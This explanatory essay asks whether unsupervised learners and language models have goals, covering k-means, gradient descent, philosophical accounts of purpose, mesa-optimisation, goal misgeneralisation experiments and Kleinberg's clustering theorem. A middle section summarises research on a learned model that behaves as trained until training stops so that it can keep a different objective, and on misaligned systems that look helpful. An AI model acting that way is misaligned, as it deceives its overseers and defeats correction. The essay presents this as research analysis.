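# When "goal" stops describing a system: the case of unsupervised learning

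## What unsupervised learning is, and what "goal" can mean

Unsupervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program finds patterns in data that has no labels or rewards. The program may group similar items, compress the data, or predict one part of the data from another. Companies use it to sort photographs and flag unusual payments, and the language models behind today's chatbots begin their training this way.

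People often say that a chess program's goal is to win and that an unsupervised learner's goal is to learn. From the first claim, an observer can predict that the program won't give up its queen for nothing, and if it did so game after game, that would be evidence against the claim. It is much less clear what "its goal is to learn" adds to "it learns."

Researchers differ on this. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in a conversation published by the research news site AIhub that a modern way to formulate a goal is in terms of reward. By that standard, a program that receives no reward would seem to have no goal. In *Unsupervised learning*, an article for the AI company DeepMind, Graves and Clancy (2019) described the approach as an attempt to "learn everything that can be learned about the data" and wrote that the program "learns for the sake of learning".

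### Three ways to train a program

Graves and Clancy compare the main kinds of machine learning to parts of a toddler's day. Her grandmother points out ducks (supervised learning) and applauds when she solves a block puzzle (reinforcement learning), but for most of the day the child just explores (unsupervised learning).

In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer. TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020) explains that training a program to classify images requires a vast number of images that people have labelled with their class. If the program answers "cat" for a photograph labelled "dog", the training corrects it.

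Reinforcement learning replaces the answers with a score. A chess program plays a game against itself and receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely.

An unsupervised program gets neither. Suppose it has to sort six photographs into two groups using only their brightness: 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10. A standard method, k-means clustering, starts from two guesses for the centres of the groups, say 1 and 2. It assigns each photograph to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. The centres go from 1 and 2 to 1 and 6.4, then to 2 and 9, where they stay. The program may well have separated night scenes from day scenes, though nobody gave it those categories.

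### What happens in training

Programs of this sort contain adjustable numbers called *parameters*. In a speech that TechTalks reported, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, said that engineers define such a system's architecture and adjust its parameters, which can number in the billions, rather than programming it directly.

The *loss* is the number that the adjustments reduce. For the photographs, it is the sum of the squared distances between each photograph and its centre, and it falls from 150 to 4.

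Large systems mostly use *gradient descent*, which a toy language model can illustrate. Its training data is ten copies of "The (blank) chases the antelope in the savanna", seven with "lion" in the gap and three with "cheetah". The sentence is adapted from Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an article by LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra. The model has one parameter, $s$. It gives "lion" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and "cheetah" the rest. Its loss on a sentence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word in the gap, so the loss is large when that probability is close to zero.

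At $s = 0$ both words get probability 0.5 and the average loss is 0.693. The slope of the loss there is $p - 0.7 = -0.2$, so raising $s$ a little lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves $s$ against the slope, here by the full 0.2. That raises the probability of "lion" to 0.55 and lowers the loss to 0.658. Further steps move that probability towards 0.7, where the slope is zero and the loss is 0.611. No value of $s$ gives a lower loss, because three of the ten sentences contain "cheetah".

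The process that makes these changes is the *training procedure*. When it stops, the result is the *trained model*, a fixed function from inputs to outputs. In the toy case, this function gives "lion" a probability of 0.7 every time it runs.

Two more terms come from the study of decisions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a chess program's policy might give one move a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 in some position. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. If a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, a bold move that wins 60% of the time, draws 20% and loses 20% is worth 0.70 on average, and a safe move that wins 40%, draws 50% and loses 10% is worth 0.65. A player who needs only half a point to win the tournament might value a draw at 0.9, which makes the safe move worth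 0.85 and the bold move 0.78. The two utility functions lead to different predictions about which move the player will choose, and it is hard to see what "its goal is to learn" would rule out in the same way.

### Why LeCun prefers "self-supervised"

Every gap in the savanna example has a right answer, which is odd for a method called unsupervised. LeCun and Misra accordingly called "unsupervised learning" an ill-defined and misleading term. The supervision comes from the data. The program hides part of a text, predicts it from the rest and checks the prediction against what it hid. It repeats this so often that it gets far more feedback than standard supervised or reinforcement methods provide. For example, a program can check nearly a thousand next-word predictions against a 1,000-word text, but it gets only one result from a game of chess.

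Their preferred name is *self-supervised learning*. IBM's *What is self-supervised learning?* treats it as technically a subset of unsupervised learning, because nobody has to label the data, but says it measures performance against a ground truth, much as supervised learning does. By that description, the example of the six photographs is unsupervised but not self-supervised, because the k-means program hides none of the data and has no correct grouping to check its own against.

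When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton in 2025, Sutton denied that language models have any ground truth, since in a conversation they don't predict what the other person will say. Patel replied that one can ask them for a prediction. The two seem to have different moments in mind. During training there is always a next word to check a prediction against, but in an ordinary conversation the other person's reply does not adjust the model's parameters.

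### Steering by feedback

This vocabulary doesn't settle what it is to *have* a goal. Three accounts keep coming up, and the one closest to engineering dates from the Second World War. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set out to make purpose a respectable scientific notion in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell arrived.

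"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. The paper admitted that this definition was vague. Its account of negative feedback is more precise, with the remaining distance from the goal controlling what the object does next. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism qualifies because signals from the target keep correcting its course. A clock doesn't qualify, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands move towards no particular final condition.

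Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews the later history of the idea. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two observable marks of goal-directedness. *Plasticity* means the system can reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points. *Persistence* means it stays on course when something disturbs it. His example of both was the way the body keeps the water content of the blood at 90%.

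A thermostat easily passes Rosenblueth and colleagues' test, though they never mention one. Set to 20 degrees in a room at 17, it runs the heating until the room reaches 20, and if someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer.

Okasha thinks the account has still arguably failed, because no version of it meets three requirements at once. First, it must exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, since otherwise almost anything that comes to rest would count as goal-directed. Nagel added a requirement to rule out such cases, though Okasha finds it somewhat obscure. Second, the account must single out *the* goal, but a thermostat that holds the air at 20 degrees also holds its own sensor at 20 degrees. Third, it must allow for goals that a system never reaches or that do not exist. A salmon may head for a home stream that has since dried up, in which case the goal no longer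 exists and cannot send it signals.

### An inner picture of the wanted state

The salmon example is a reason to look inside the system, which Okasha regards as the most promising way to keep goals objective. On the representation account, a system has a goal when some inner state represents the desired condition and helps cause the behaviour. In the simplest case, the system compares that inner state with its actual situation and acts to change the situation. The inner state need not be conscious. Because it exists before the action, the account doesn't require future events to cause present ones.

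Outward behaviour is a poor guide to whether such a state exists. Portia spiders appear to plan their detours to prey they can no longer see, but according to experiments that Okasha cites, they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and experimenters then condition it to dislike the reward. If the rat still presses the lever, it is acting from habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for the same caution with AI: a system with a misaligned internal objective may still behave helpfully because doing so serves that objective.

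The thermostat is an awkward case for this account. Its dial setting stands for a temperature, and the mechanism acts on the gap between the setting and the room, so strictly it qualifies. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, pointed out that the same mechanism with different attachments would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The setting by itself probably doesn't represent anything as definite as a warm room.

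*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that a system whose algorithm only minimises a loss could still acquire, as a by-product, states that play the role of beliefs. That seems right, but a belief is not a goal. A model that gives "lion" 0.7 and "cheetah" 0.3 may represent how things are in the savanna, but nothing in it so far represents how they should be.

### Prediction from wants

Dennett starts by asking how people predict things. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner relies on physics. Someone who predicts when an alarm clock will ring from its setting relies on its design, and need not know whether a spring or a battery drives it. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to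 get what it wants. For example, they might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it "knows" that doing so would lose a rook. Dennett holds that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great quantity.

Dennett himself raises the worry that this would give everything a goal. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as it would if it wanted above all to stay where it is. He excludes the lectern because attributing that desire to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. People already knew it would do nothing, and they chose the desire to match.

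A thermostat has a goal on Dennett's account, though he calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, says the usefulness of describing the thermostat by its goal depends on the observer: a resident does best to think of it as keeping the house at a temperature, while a technician who has to repair it does better to think about the mechanism. Jonathan Bennett wanted a stricter rule. He argued in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and that no single mechanical explanation covers just those cases, so "it wants food" unites facts that nothing else unites. A simple thermostat would fail his condition, since one switch accounts for everything it does.

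Dennett argues that goals are not just in the eye of the beholder, because although we are free to decide whether to take the intentional stance, whether it then succeeds is an objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. The two views may be closer than they sound, since people can check how well a stated model fits, and researchers have built measures on that idea. The harder problem in their paper is which goal to state. If a tennis player wins in under an hour, we can't tell from that match alone whether the player wanted to win or to win in under an hour.

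### The photograph sorter

The accounts disagree more about the program with the six photographs than about the thermostat. The feedback account has some support while the program trains, because the program seems to persist. If someone moves the centre from 9 to 5, the next round moves it back to 9, since the photographs at 8, 9 and 10 are still nearer to 5 than to 2. Once training stops, the sorter corrects nothing. It puts a new photograph of brightness 6 with the bright ones, because 6 is three away from 9 and four away from 2, and it would keep doing so even if every such photograph turned out to be a night scene.

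The case for a goal is weaker on the representation account. The centres represent what the photographs are like. A thermostat has its set point from the start, but this program has no description of the final grouping, which nobody knows until it has finished. K-means can also run without calculating the loss, just by assigning and averaging, which weakens the reply that the wanted state is "low loss".

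Anyone who knows the nearest-centre rule can predict every output exactly, so attributing a goal to the system adds little to prediction. Someone who does not know the rule could use "it keeps similar photographs together" to guess where the photograph of brightness 9.5 will go, but could not use "it aims to learn" that way.

A claim that a system has a goal can be tested with several questions, in roughly this order. The first is whether the goal belongs to the training procedure, the trained model or the people who built them. The second is whether "to learn" names an objective or only describes what happens. The next two are what behaviour would show the claim to be false, and whether measurements show that the goal predicts behaviour better than chance. The last two are whether the system could gain by changing its own data, and whether it acts in order to learn.

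## Deciding what is supposed to have the goal

People often say that a language model's goal is to predict the next word. The goal could belong to the designers, the training procedure, the trained model or the product customers use, and the claim means something different in each case.

### Four possible owners

The claim about the designers is true if they wanted a model that predicts text well and chose the loss for that reason. It also gives us reason to expect that they will look for the fault if the model's predictions get worse. For a company that sells a chatbot, the claim is at best partly true, because the company wants a useful chatbot. If another training task produced a better one for the same money, the company would presumably switch.

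The claim about the training procedure is true if the procedure changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the prediction loss. Gradient descent on the lion-and-cheetah model does this. If someone interrupts training and sets the parameter $s$ to 2, "lion" gets a probability of 0.88, and further training steps lower it towards 0.7. The claim predicts this kind of correction, but only while training runs.

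The claim is true of the trained model only if something about the model itself steers it towards accuracy. Such a model should do something to stay accurate when conditions change. Suppose cheetahs multiply in the savanna, and seven out of ten new sentences now have "cheetah" in the gap. The toy model still gives "lion" a probability of 0.7, so its average loss on the new sentences would be 0.950. If training had continued on those sentences, it would have lowered that probability to 0.3 and the average loss to 0.611. The claim is therefore true of the training procedure but not of the trained model.

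The product is the trained model plus a rule for picking words from its probabilities, and usually some instructions, filters and tools. If the rule is to pick the most probable word, a product built on the toy model writes "lion" every time, although the model gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.3. The product also has no independent next word to predict, because whatever it writes becomes the next word. "Its goal is to settle customers' complaints" might describe such a product much better than "its goal is to predict the next word". From that description we can predict, for example, that the product will ask for a missing order number.

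### What remains when training stops

Once training stops, an engineer may still measure the loss to see how good the model is, but the computer no longer uses the loss to adjust the parameters.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that a finished model's output no longer depends on the training objective. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what people or procedures have optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap has a purpose, because a designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but it has no goal, because the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

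The toy model shows why nobody can infer the training objective from the trained model alone. Suppose the engineers had replaced its logarithmic loss with the squared error, which averages $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$ over the ten sentences and is also lowest at $p = 0.7$. Another engineer could skip training and set $s = 0.847$ by hand, which gives 0.7 as well. All three models are the same function. If a model's goal were whatever loss produced it, two would have different goals and the third would have none, even though no test could tell the models apart.

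The training objective still explains why the model gives "lion" a probability of 0.7 rather than 0.2, and it's a good guide to what the model will do with more sentences of the same kind.

### Turner on policies and reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks that reinforcement learning encourages the confusion by calling its trained networks "agents". He prefers "policy", which implies nothing about planning or goals. Some policies may plan towards a goal, but someone has to establish that by studying them. Researchers were already using "agent" before deep learning, so the name is no evidence about what today's training produces. By the same reasoning, the fact that researchers haven't called a network trained only on text an agent doesn't show that it can't plan.

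A drawback of the new word is that it departs from the textbooks. "Agent" also fits better when learning never stops, because the whole system, including the training procedure, then keeps adapting to its surroundings.

The LessWrong essay *Two notions of a goal* discusses Turner's better-known claim that reward is not the optimisation target. In training, reward is a number that determines how the parameters change, although the word suggests something the system enjoys and wants more of. Suppose trainers reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. It strengthens a computation about reward only if the network was already running one.

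One way to test whether the robot's goal is reward is to offer it a choice between rubbish in the bin with no reward and a reward with the rubbish still on the floor. A policy with that goal would reliably take the reward. Turner expects that ordinary training will rarely produce such a policy. He thinks much the same about a loss, which also changes a network without becoming its goal.

Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it received. It excludes programs that, when acting, search for the move with the highest predicted reward, since these plainly do optimise predicted reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the same forum, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments. Turner has also become less confident on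 one point. Language models are trained on text about reward before any reinforcement learning begins, so they may already contain computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

*Two notions of a goal* proposes a compromise. It calls the states that a system pursues its *target states*, and the quantity it uses to learn which states to pursue its *success metric*. Reward is then a success metric but usually not a target state. The essay argues that a learner that never stops learning must weigh the rewards it can get now against information that might lead to better ones, and that we can explain how it does this only if reward is something it optimises. That seems right for the whole learning system, but it doesn't affect Turner's point about a frozen network, which no longer learns and so doesn't face this trade-off.

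### Could training produce a model that searches?

A model might acquire an objective even if it doesn't inherit the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is such a search, and when it produces a model that also searches, they call that model a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below".

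They suggest a simple calculation of when that would happen. Measure searching in bits, where one bit halves the number of options left. Training has $P$ bits to spend and must prepare the model for $N$ situations that each need a different response. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a model that does $x$ bits of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

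$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

For example, suppose $P$ is 1,000 and training uses 100 bits to build each bit of the model's own searching. With 10 situations, a model that does no searching gets 100 bits per situation, and one that does as much as training can build gets 10. With 1,000 situations, the first gets only 1 bit and the second still gets 10. A greater variety of situations therefore favours models that search. Hubinger and colleagues, writing in 2019, called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions and said the conditions for mesa-optimisation were very poorly understood.

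Hubinger and colleagues take their examples mostly from reinforcement learning, but some of their argument carries over to text prediction. Text is very varied, and most of it was written by people with goals. They think predicting what humans do might require running something like human judgement, including human motives. That alone wouldn't give the model a goal, since a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone.

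Training also can't select a model's objective directly, because it scores only the model's outputs. In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Training rewards a lit lamp. A model that maximises button presses and one that maximises light behave identically, so training doesn't favour either.

### Does strong selection settle it?

One reply is that enough training would remove these differences. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that, with enough training in sufficiently diverse environments, a mesa-optimiser will eventually have to represent the training objective fully. If a model that pursues anything else eventually makes a mistake, and training corrects each mistake, the models that remain should be those that pursue the training objective.

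But a system can represent an objective without pursuing it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that runs through a small grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can alter the robot only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B straight away, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A robot that knew all this would go to A in the first two runs and look perfectly trained. The example assumes that the robot's objective extends across changes to its parameters and that the robot expects those changes to stop. Neither assumption is safe for ordinary systems.

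Turner has a simpler objection that doesn't depend on a scheming robot. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal object is the only red thing in every training maze, selection favours "go to the goal" and "go to red things" equally. So the strength of selection matters less than whether the training data contain cases where the candidate objectives lead to different behaviour.

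For next-word prediction, the data clearly distinguish some candidates. A model that gave high probability only to true statements would do badly on the many texts that contain mistakes, so training works against it. But a model that aims at accurate prediction and a model that just calculates the probabilities can give the same numbers on every training text. No amount of training on those texts favours either model, unless perhaps one is easier to learn.

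### Experiments in which the goals came apart

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments on this question in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on games in which two goals coincided, then tested them on games in which the goals diverged. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a policy stays competent in the new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded.

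In CoinRun, a platform game, the character starts on the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the policy still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The policy's behaviour could also be described as heading for the end wall, rather than "go right", so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the character reached the wall, it went on through. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and the critic gave its highest values just before the wall. One training run with one reward had thus produced a policy that favoured going right and a critic that favoured the wall, and neither network favoured the coin.

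In a maze game, a policy was trained to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, and a red line, which matched its shape, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another game, a policy was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the policy went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

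Later work makes "ignored the coin" more precise. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the normally trained agent got it only 3.63 percentage points more often. The paper suggests that the trained agent could have gained that margin just by avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a success rate of 59% might look like evidence of a moderate interest in coins.

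The remedy also supports the point about data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the policy became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level were enough for a policy to pursue coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a more general remedy, training a policy to minimize its worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the most it could have got.

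The most systematic recent evidence comes from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 policies to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze, then trained most of them in a second stage with another object. Afterwards, they tested each policy 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects placed in mazes, and recorded which object it reached first.

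Training had never required a choice between two objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as $1/(1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)})$. Under this model, a policy that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

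The preferences depended on the whole history of training. Features rewarded in the first stage kept some of their value after the second, even when the second object didn't have them, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but the policy that chose the yellow gem went by colour. The last objective in training is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will favour, and so is any simple rule about which features matter most.

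These experiments are good evidence that a claim about a policy's goal can be informative and still differ from the claim about its training. They don't show that the policies search for anything internally, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The experiments all use reinforcement learning in small games, so for systems trained without rewards, they show only that we can't, in general, safely infer a model's goal from its training objective.

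### The frozen model that still learns

Language models complicate the division between a procedure that learns and a model that doesn't. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes *in-context learning* as the ability to acquire and apply new associations from the input without any change to the parameters. A user can give a model three invented words with their meanings, and the model will use them correctly for the rest of the conversation.

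A fixed function can do this because its input keeps growing. Suppose half of all documents describe a lion park, where "lion" fills nine gaps in ten, and half describe a cheetah reserve, where it fills one in ten. At the start of a document, a good predictor gives "lion" a probability of 0.5. After one sentence with "lion" in the gap, the document has a 90% chance of being about the lion park, so the predictor gives "lion" $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ in the next gap. The frozen predictor does learn, but only within a document, and it starts the next one at 0.5 again.

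Researchers disagree about how real models learn from examples in their input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the account that comes closest to assigning the model an objective. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and their *attention* layers combine information from different parts of the input. The paper proves that a simplified attention layer can reproduce one step of gradient descent on examples in the input.

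Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the partner of 3. Gradient descent would fit a rule $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$. The loss is half the average squared error, and its slope at $w = 0$ is $-5$. Subtracting 0.4 times the slope from $w$ gives $w = 2$, so the answer is 6. The attention layer instead multiplies each known $y$ by its own $x$ and by the new $x$, adds the results and scales the sum: $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 6$.

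Von Oswald and colleagues then tested whether training finds this solution unaided. They trained a single simplified layer on a stream of new regression problems, usually with ten examples each, and it performed identically to one step of gradient descent. The learned parameters matched their construction after they corrected for equivalent ways of writing the parameters. They conclude that such transformers become mesa-optimisers.

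That is debatable under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, at least for the single layer. The definition requires a search and an objective represented inside the system, but the layer calculates a weighted sum in one pass. Like k-means, it doesn't need to calculate a loss. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process in large models. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to next-word training, proposing that the model builds a small temporary model of each sequence and improves it as more of the sequence arrives.

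Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the earlier experiments trained networks specifically for in-context learning, whereas language models acquire the ability by training on ordinary text. They tested LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on such text, and found that putting examples in its input changed its outputs differently than training it on the same examples by gradient descent did. They regard the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

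How language models learn from examples in a prompt still seems to be an open question. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several competing accounts, including gradient descent and the kind of probabilistic inference in the lion-park example. Other research looks for the components responsible. *Induction heads* are parts of attention layers that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came after it, and *function-vector heads* carry a compact representation of the task. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models rely mainly on function-vector heads when they learn from a few examples.

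*Context Collapse* (2026) remarks that in-context learning blurs the boundary between training and inference. It does blur where the word "learns" applies, but it gives less support for attributing a goal to the model, because these accounts all explain how the model uses the examples without assuming that it wants to learn from them. If the gradient-descent account turned out to be right for large models, they would have something like an inner objective, but it would concern how well a temporary rule fits the text so far.

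### Mistakes to look for in a text

The most common mistake is to infer a model's goal from its training objective, as in "training lowered its prediction error, so the model wants to predict accurately." The CoinRun policy is a counterexample, since training rewarded it for collecting coins and it ran past them. To claim that a model has the goal of predicting accurately, a writer needs evidence from situations where that goal and other possible goals would lead to different behavior.

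The opposite mistake is to use a fact about the training procedure to rule out goals in the model. People who make it usually say "just" or "only", as in "it's just a next-word predictor, so it can't have goals". Brown and Young's policies had consistent preferences between objects that their training never compared, so this inference isn't safe either. Deciding whether a language model has goals of its own requires evidence about that model.

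Sometimes the subject changes halfway through a sentence. In "the AI tries to minimise its loss, so it will resist being switched off", the first half is about gradient descent and the second half is about the finished model. Replacing "the AI" and "it" with those names makes the gap in the argument obvious. The word "agent" can hide the same gap when a writer uses it for any trained network and then reasons from what agents usually do.

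Advertisements tend to attribute the company's aims to the model, for instance by saying that an assistant "wants to help". News reports more often confuse the model with the product. "The model refused to answer" may describe the action of a filter that the company added afterwards. If a report mentions neither the instructions nor the filters, readers cannot tell what caused the refusal.

The claim that a chatbot "learns from every conversation" may mean that the model uses what the user said earlier, or that the company later trains it on the transcripts. A user can partly check which is happening by telling the chatbot an invented word, then asking about it in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off. If the word is gone, the model was using the text of the first conversation, though the company may still train its next model on the transcript.

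## Deciding whether "to learn" names an objective

Once it's clear that a claim is about the training procedure, we can ask whether "its goal is to learn" is enough to predict what the procedure will do. A program could follow the instruction "learn everything that can be learned about the data" by storing a copy of the data, but Graves and Clancy call that sort of memorisation uninteresting. They want a model of the class that the data came from, for example all photographs of horses rather than one particular photograph. Many models fit the same data, and the instruction to learn doesn't specify which one the procedure should produce.

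### Two things to learn from four points

Take the points 0, 1, 9 and 10. K-means, the method that sorted the six photographs, has to be told how many groups to make. With two groups and starting centres at 0 and 1, it goes through these steps:

| Step | Centres | Groups | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign each point to the nearer centre | 0 and 1 | {0} and {1, 9, 10} | 145 |
| Move each centre to its group's average | 0 and 6.67 | {0} and {1, 9, 10} | 48.7 |
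| Assign again | 0 and 6.67 | {0, 1} and {9, 10} | 17.6 |
| Move again | 0.5 and 9.5 | {0, 1} and {9, 10} | 1 |

Further rounds change nothing. The program has found two tight groups with a wide gap between them.

Another program fits a bell curve to the same points. A bell curve has two parameters, its mean and its variance, and the program picks the values that make the data most probable. The mean is 5 and the variance is $(25 + 16 + 16 + 25)/4 = 20.5$. This curve peaks at 5, in the middle of the gap, and under it a new point has a 17% chance of falling between 4 and 6.

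Both programs learned from the data. Someone who knew only that a program's goal was to learn could not have predicted whether it would report a gap or a peak around 5.

The programs differ in their loss and in their class of models, meaning the set of answers that training can choose from. Changing the class alone can change the result. The loss for the single bell curve, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability density at each point, is 2.93. With two bell curves, centred on 0.5 and 9.5 with a variance of 0.25 each, the same loss falls to 1.42 and the program recovers the two groups. With four, the program can centre one on each point and keep narrowing them, so the loss falls without limit and the program memorises the data.

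The k-means loss can't determine the number of groups either. The lowest possible sum falls from 82 with one group to 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four, so whoever runs the program has to decide that two is enough.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Perhaps these are just crude methods, and a better one would find the structure that is really there. Jon Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked what such a method would have to be like. He considered any rule that takes the distances between points and returns a grouping, with as many groups as it likes, and he set three conditions:

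- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the grouping unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether someone measured in miles or kilometres.
- *Richness*: for every possible grouping of the points, some set of distances leads the rule to return it.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the grouping stays the same.

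Each condition sounds reasonable, but no rule satisfies all three.

No rule can satisfy richness, scale invariance and consistency together. By richness, some distances make the rule leave every point on its own, and others make it put all the points in one group. Suppose, for instance, that it leaves four points separate when every pair is 5 apart, and that it puts points at 0, 1, 9 and 10 in one group. Multiplying the second set of distances by 5 puts the points at 0, 5, 45 and 50. By scale invariance, they still form one group. But every pair is now at least 5 apart, so these distances are also the first set with some of the gaps widened, and by consistency the points must stay separate.

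With four or more points, the conflict remains even if one big group and all-separate points don't count as real groupings and a rule is free never to return them. The same conflict arises between any grouping and a finer version of it.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. Three rules that join neighbouring points, and differ only in when they stop, each satisfy a different pair. A rule that joins points up to 2 apart turns 0, 1, 9 and 10 into two groups, but leaves them all separate if the distances triple, so it fails scale invariance. A rule that always stops at two groups fails richness. A rule that joins points whose distance is at most a fifth of the largest distance fails consistency. It keeps 0, 3 and 10 separate because the limit is 2, but if the last point moves to 30, the limit rises to 6 and the rule joins 0 and 3.

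K-means with a fixed number of groups does worse than these. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) shows that it violates consistency as well as richness, even for points in ordinary space.

### What the theorem leaves open

In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that clustering can be defined, although people often take Kleinberg's result to mean that it can't. They trace the contradiction mostly to how Kleinberg stated the consistency condition. Tightening the groups should make us more confident in a grouping, but it need not remain the best one, because the same change may improve another grouping even more. For example, if six groups drift together in pairs, three groups may become the better description.

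They therefore put the conditions on measures of how good a grouping is, rather than on rules that produce one. Consistency then requires only that the change does not worsen the grouping's score, and the contradiction disappears. One measure they propose, the *weakest link*, is the longest step needed to connect any two points in the same group through a chain of that group's points, divided by the shortest distance between two groups. Smaller scores are better. For the points 0, 1, 9 and 10, the grouping {0, 1} and {9, 10} scores 1/8, and {0} and {1, 9, 10} scores 8.

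That preserves the idea of a good grouping but not of a single best one, because different measures satisfy the conditions and may disagree with each other or with k-means. Suppose seven houses stand along a road at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 13 kilometres, and we want two groups. Under the weakest-link measure, the best split puts the house at 13 on its own, with a score of 0.67 against 1.5 for every other way of cutting the road in two. Under k-means, the best split is between 6 and 8, with a sum of squares of 32.7 against 70 for the first split. Which grouping to use depends on the purpose, which the positions of the houses don't determine. The first is right for tracing a crop disease that can jump two kilometres but not three, while the second is much better for placing two ambulance stations.

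Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, find another way around the theorem by letting the method return groups within groups. If a large group develops two tight halves, a nested answer can include both the large group and its halves, whereas a flat answer can include only one or the other. They adapt Kleinberg's conditions to nested answers, add the requirement that the names of the points make no difference, and prove that a method can satisfy all of these conditions at once.

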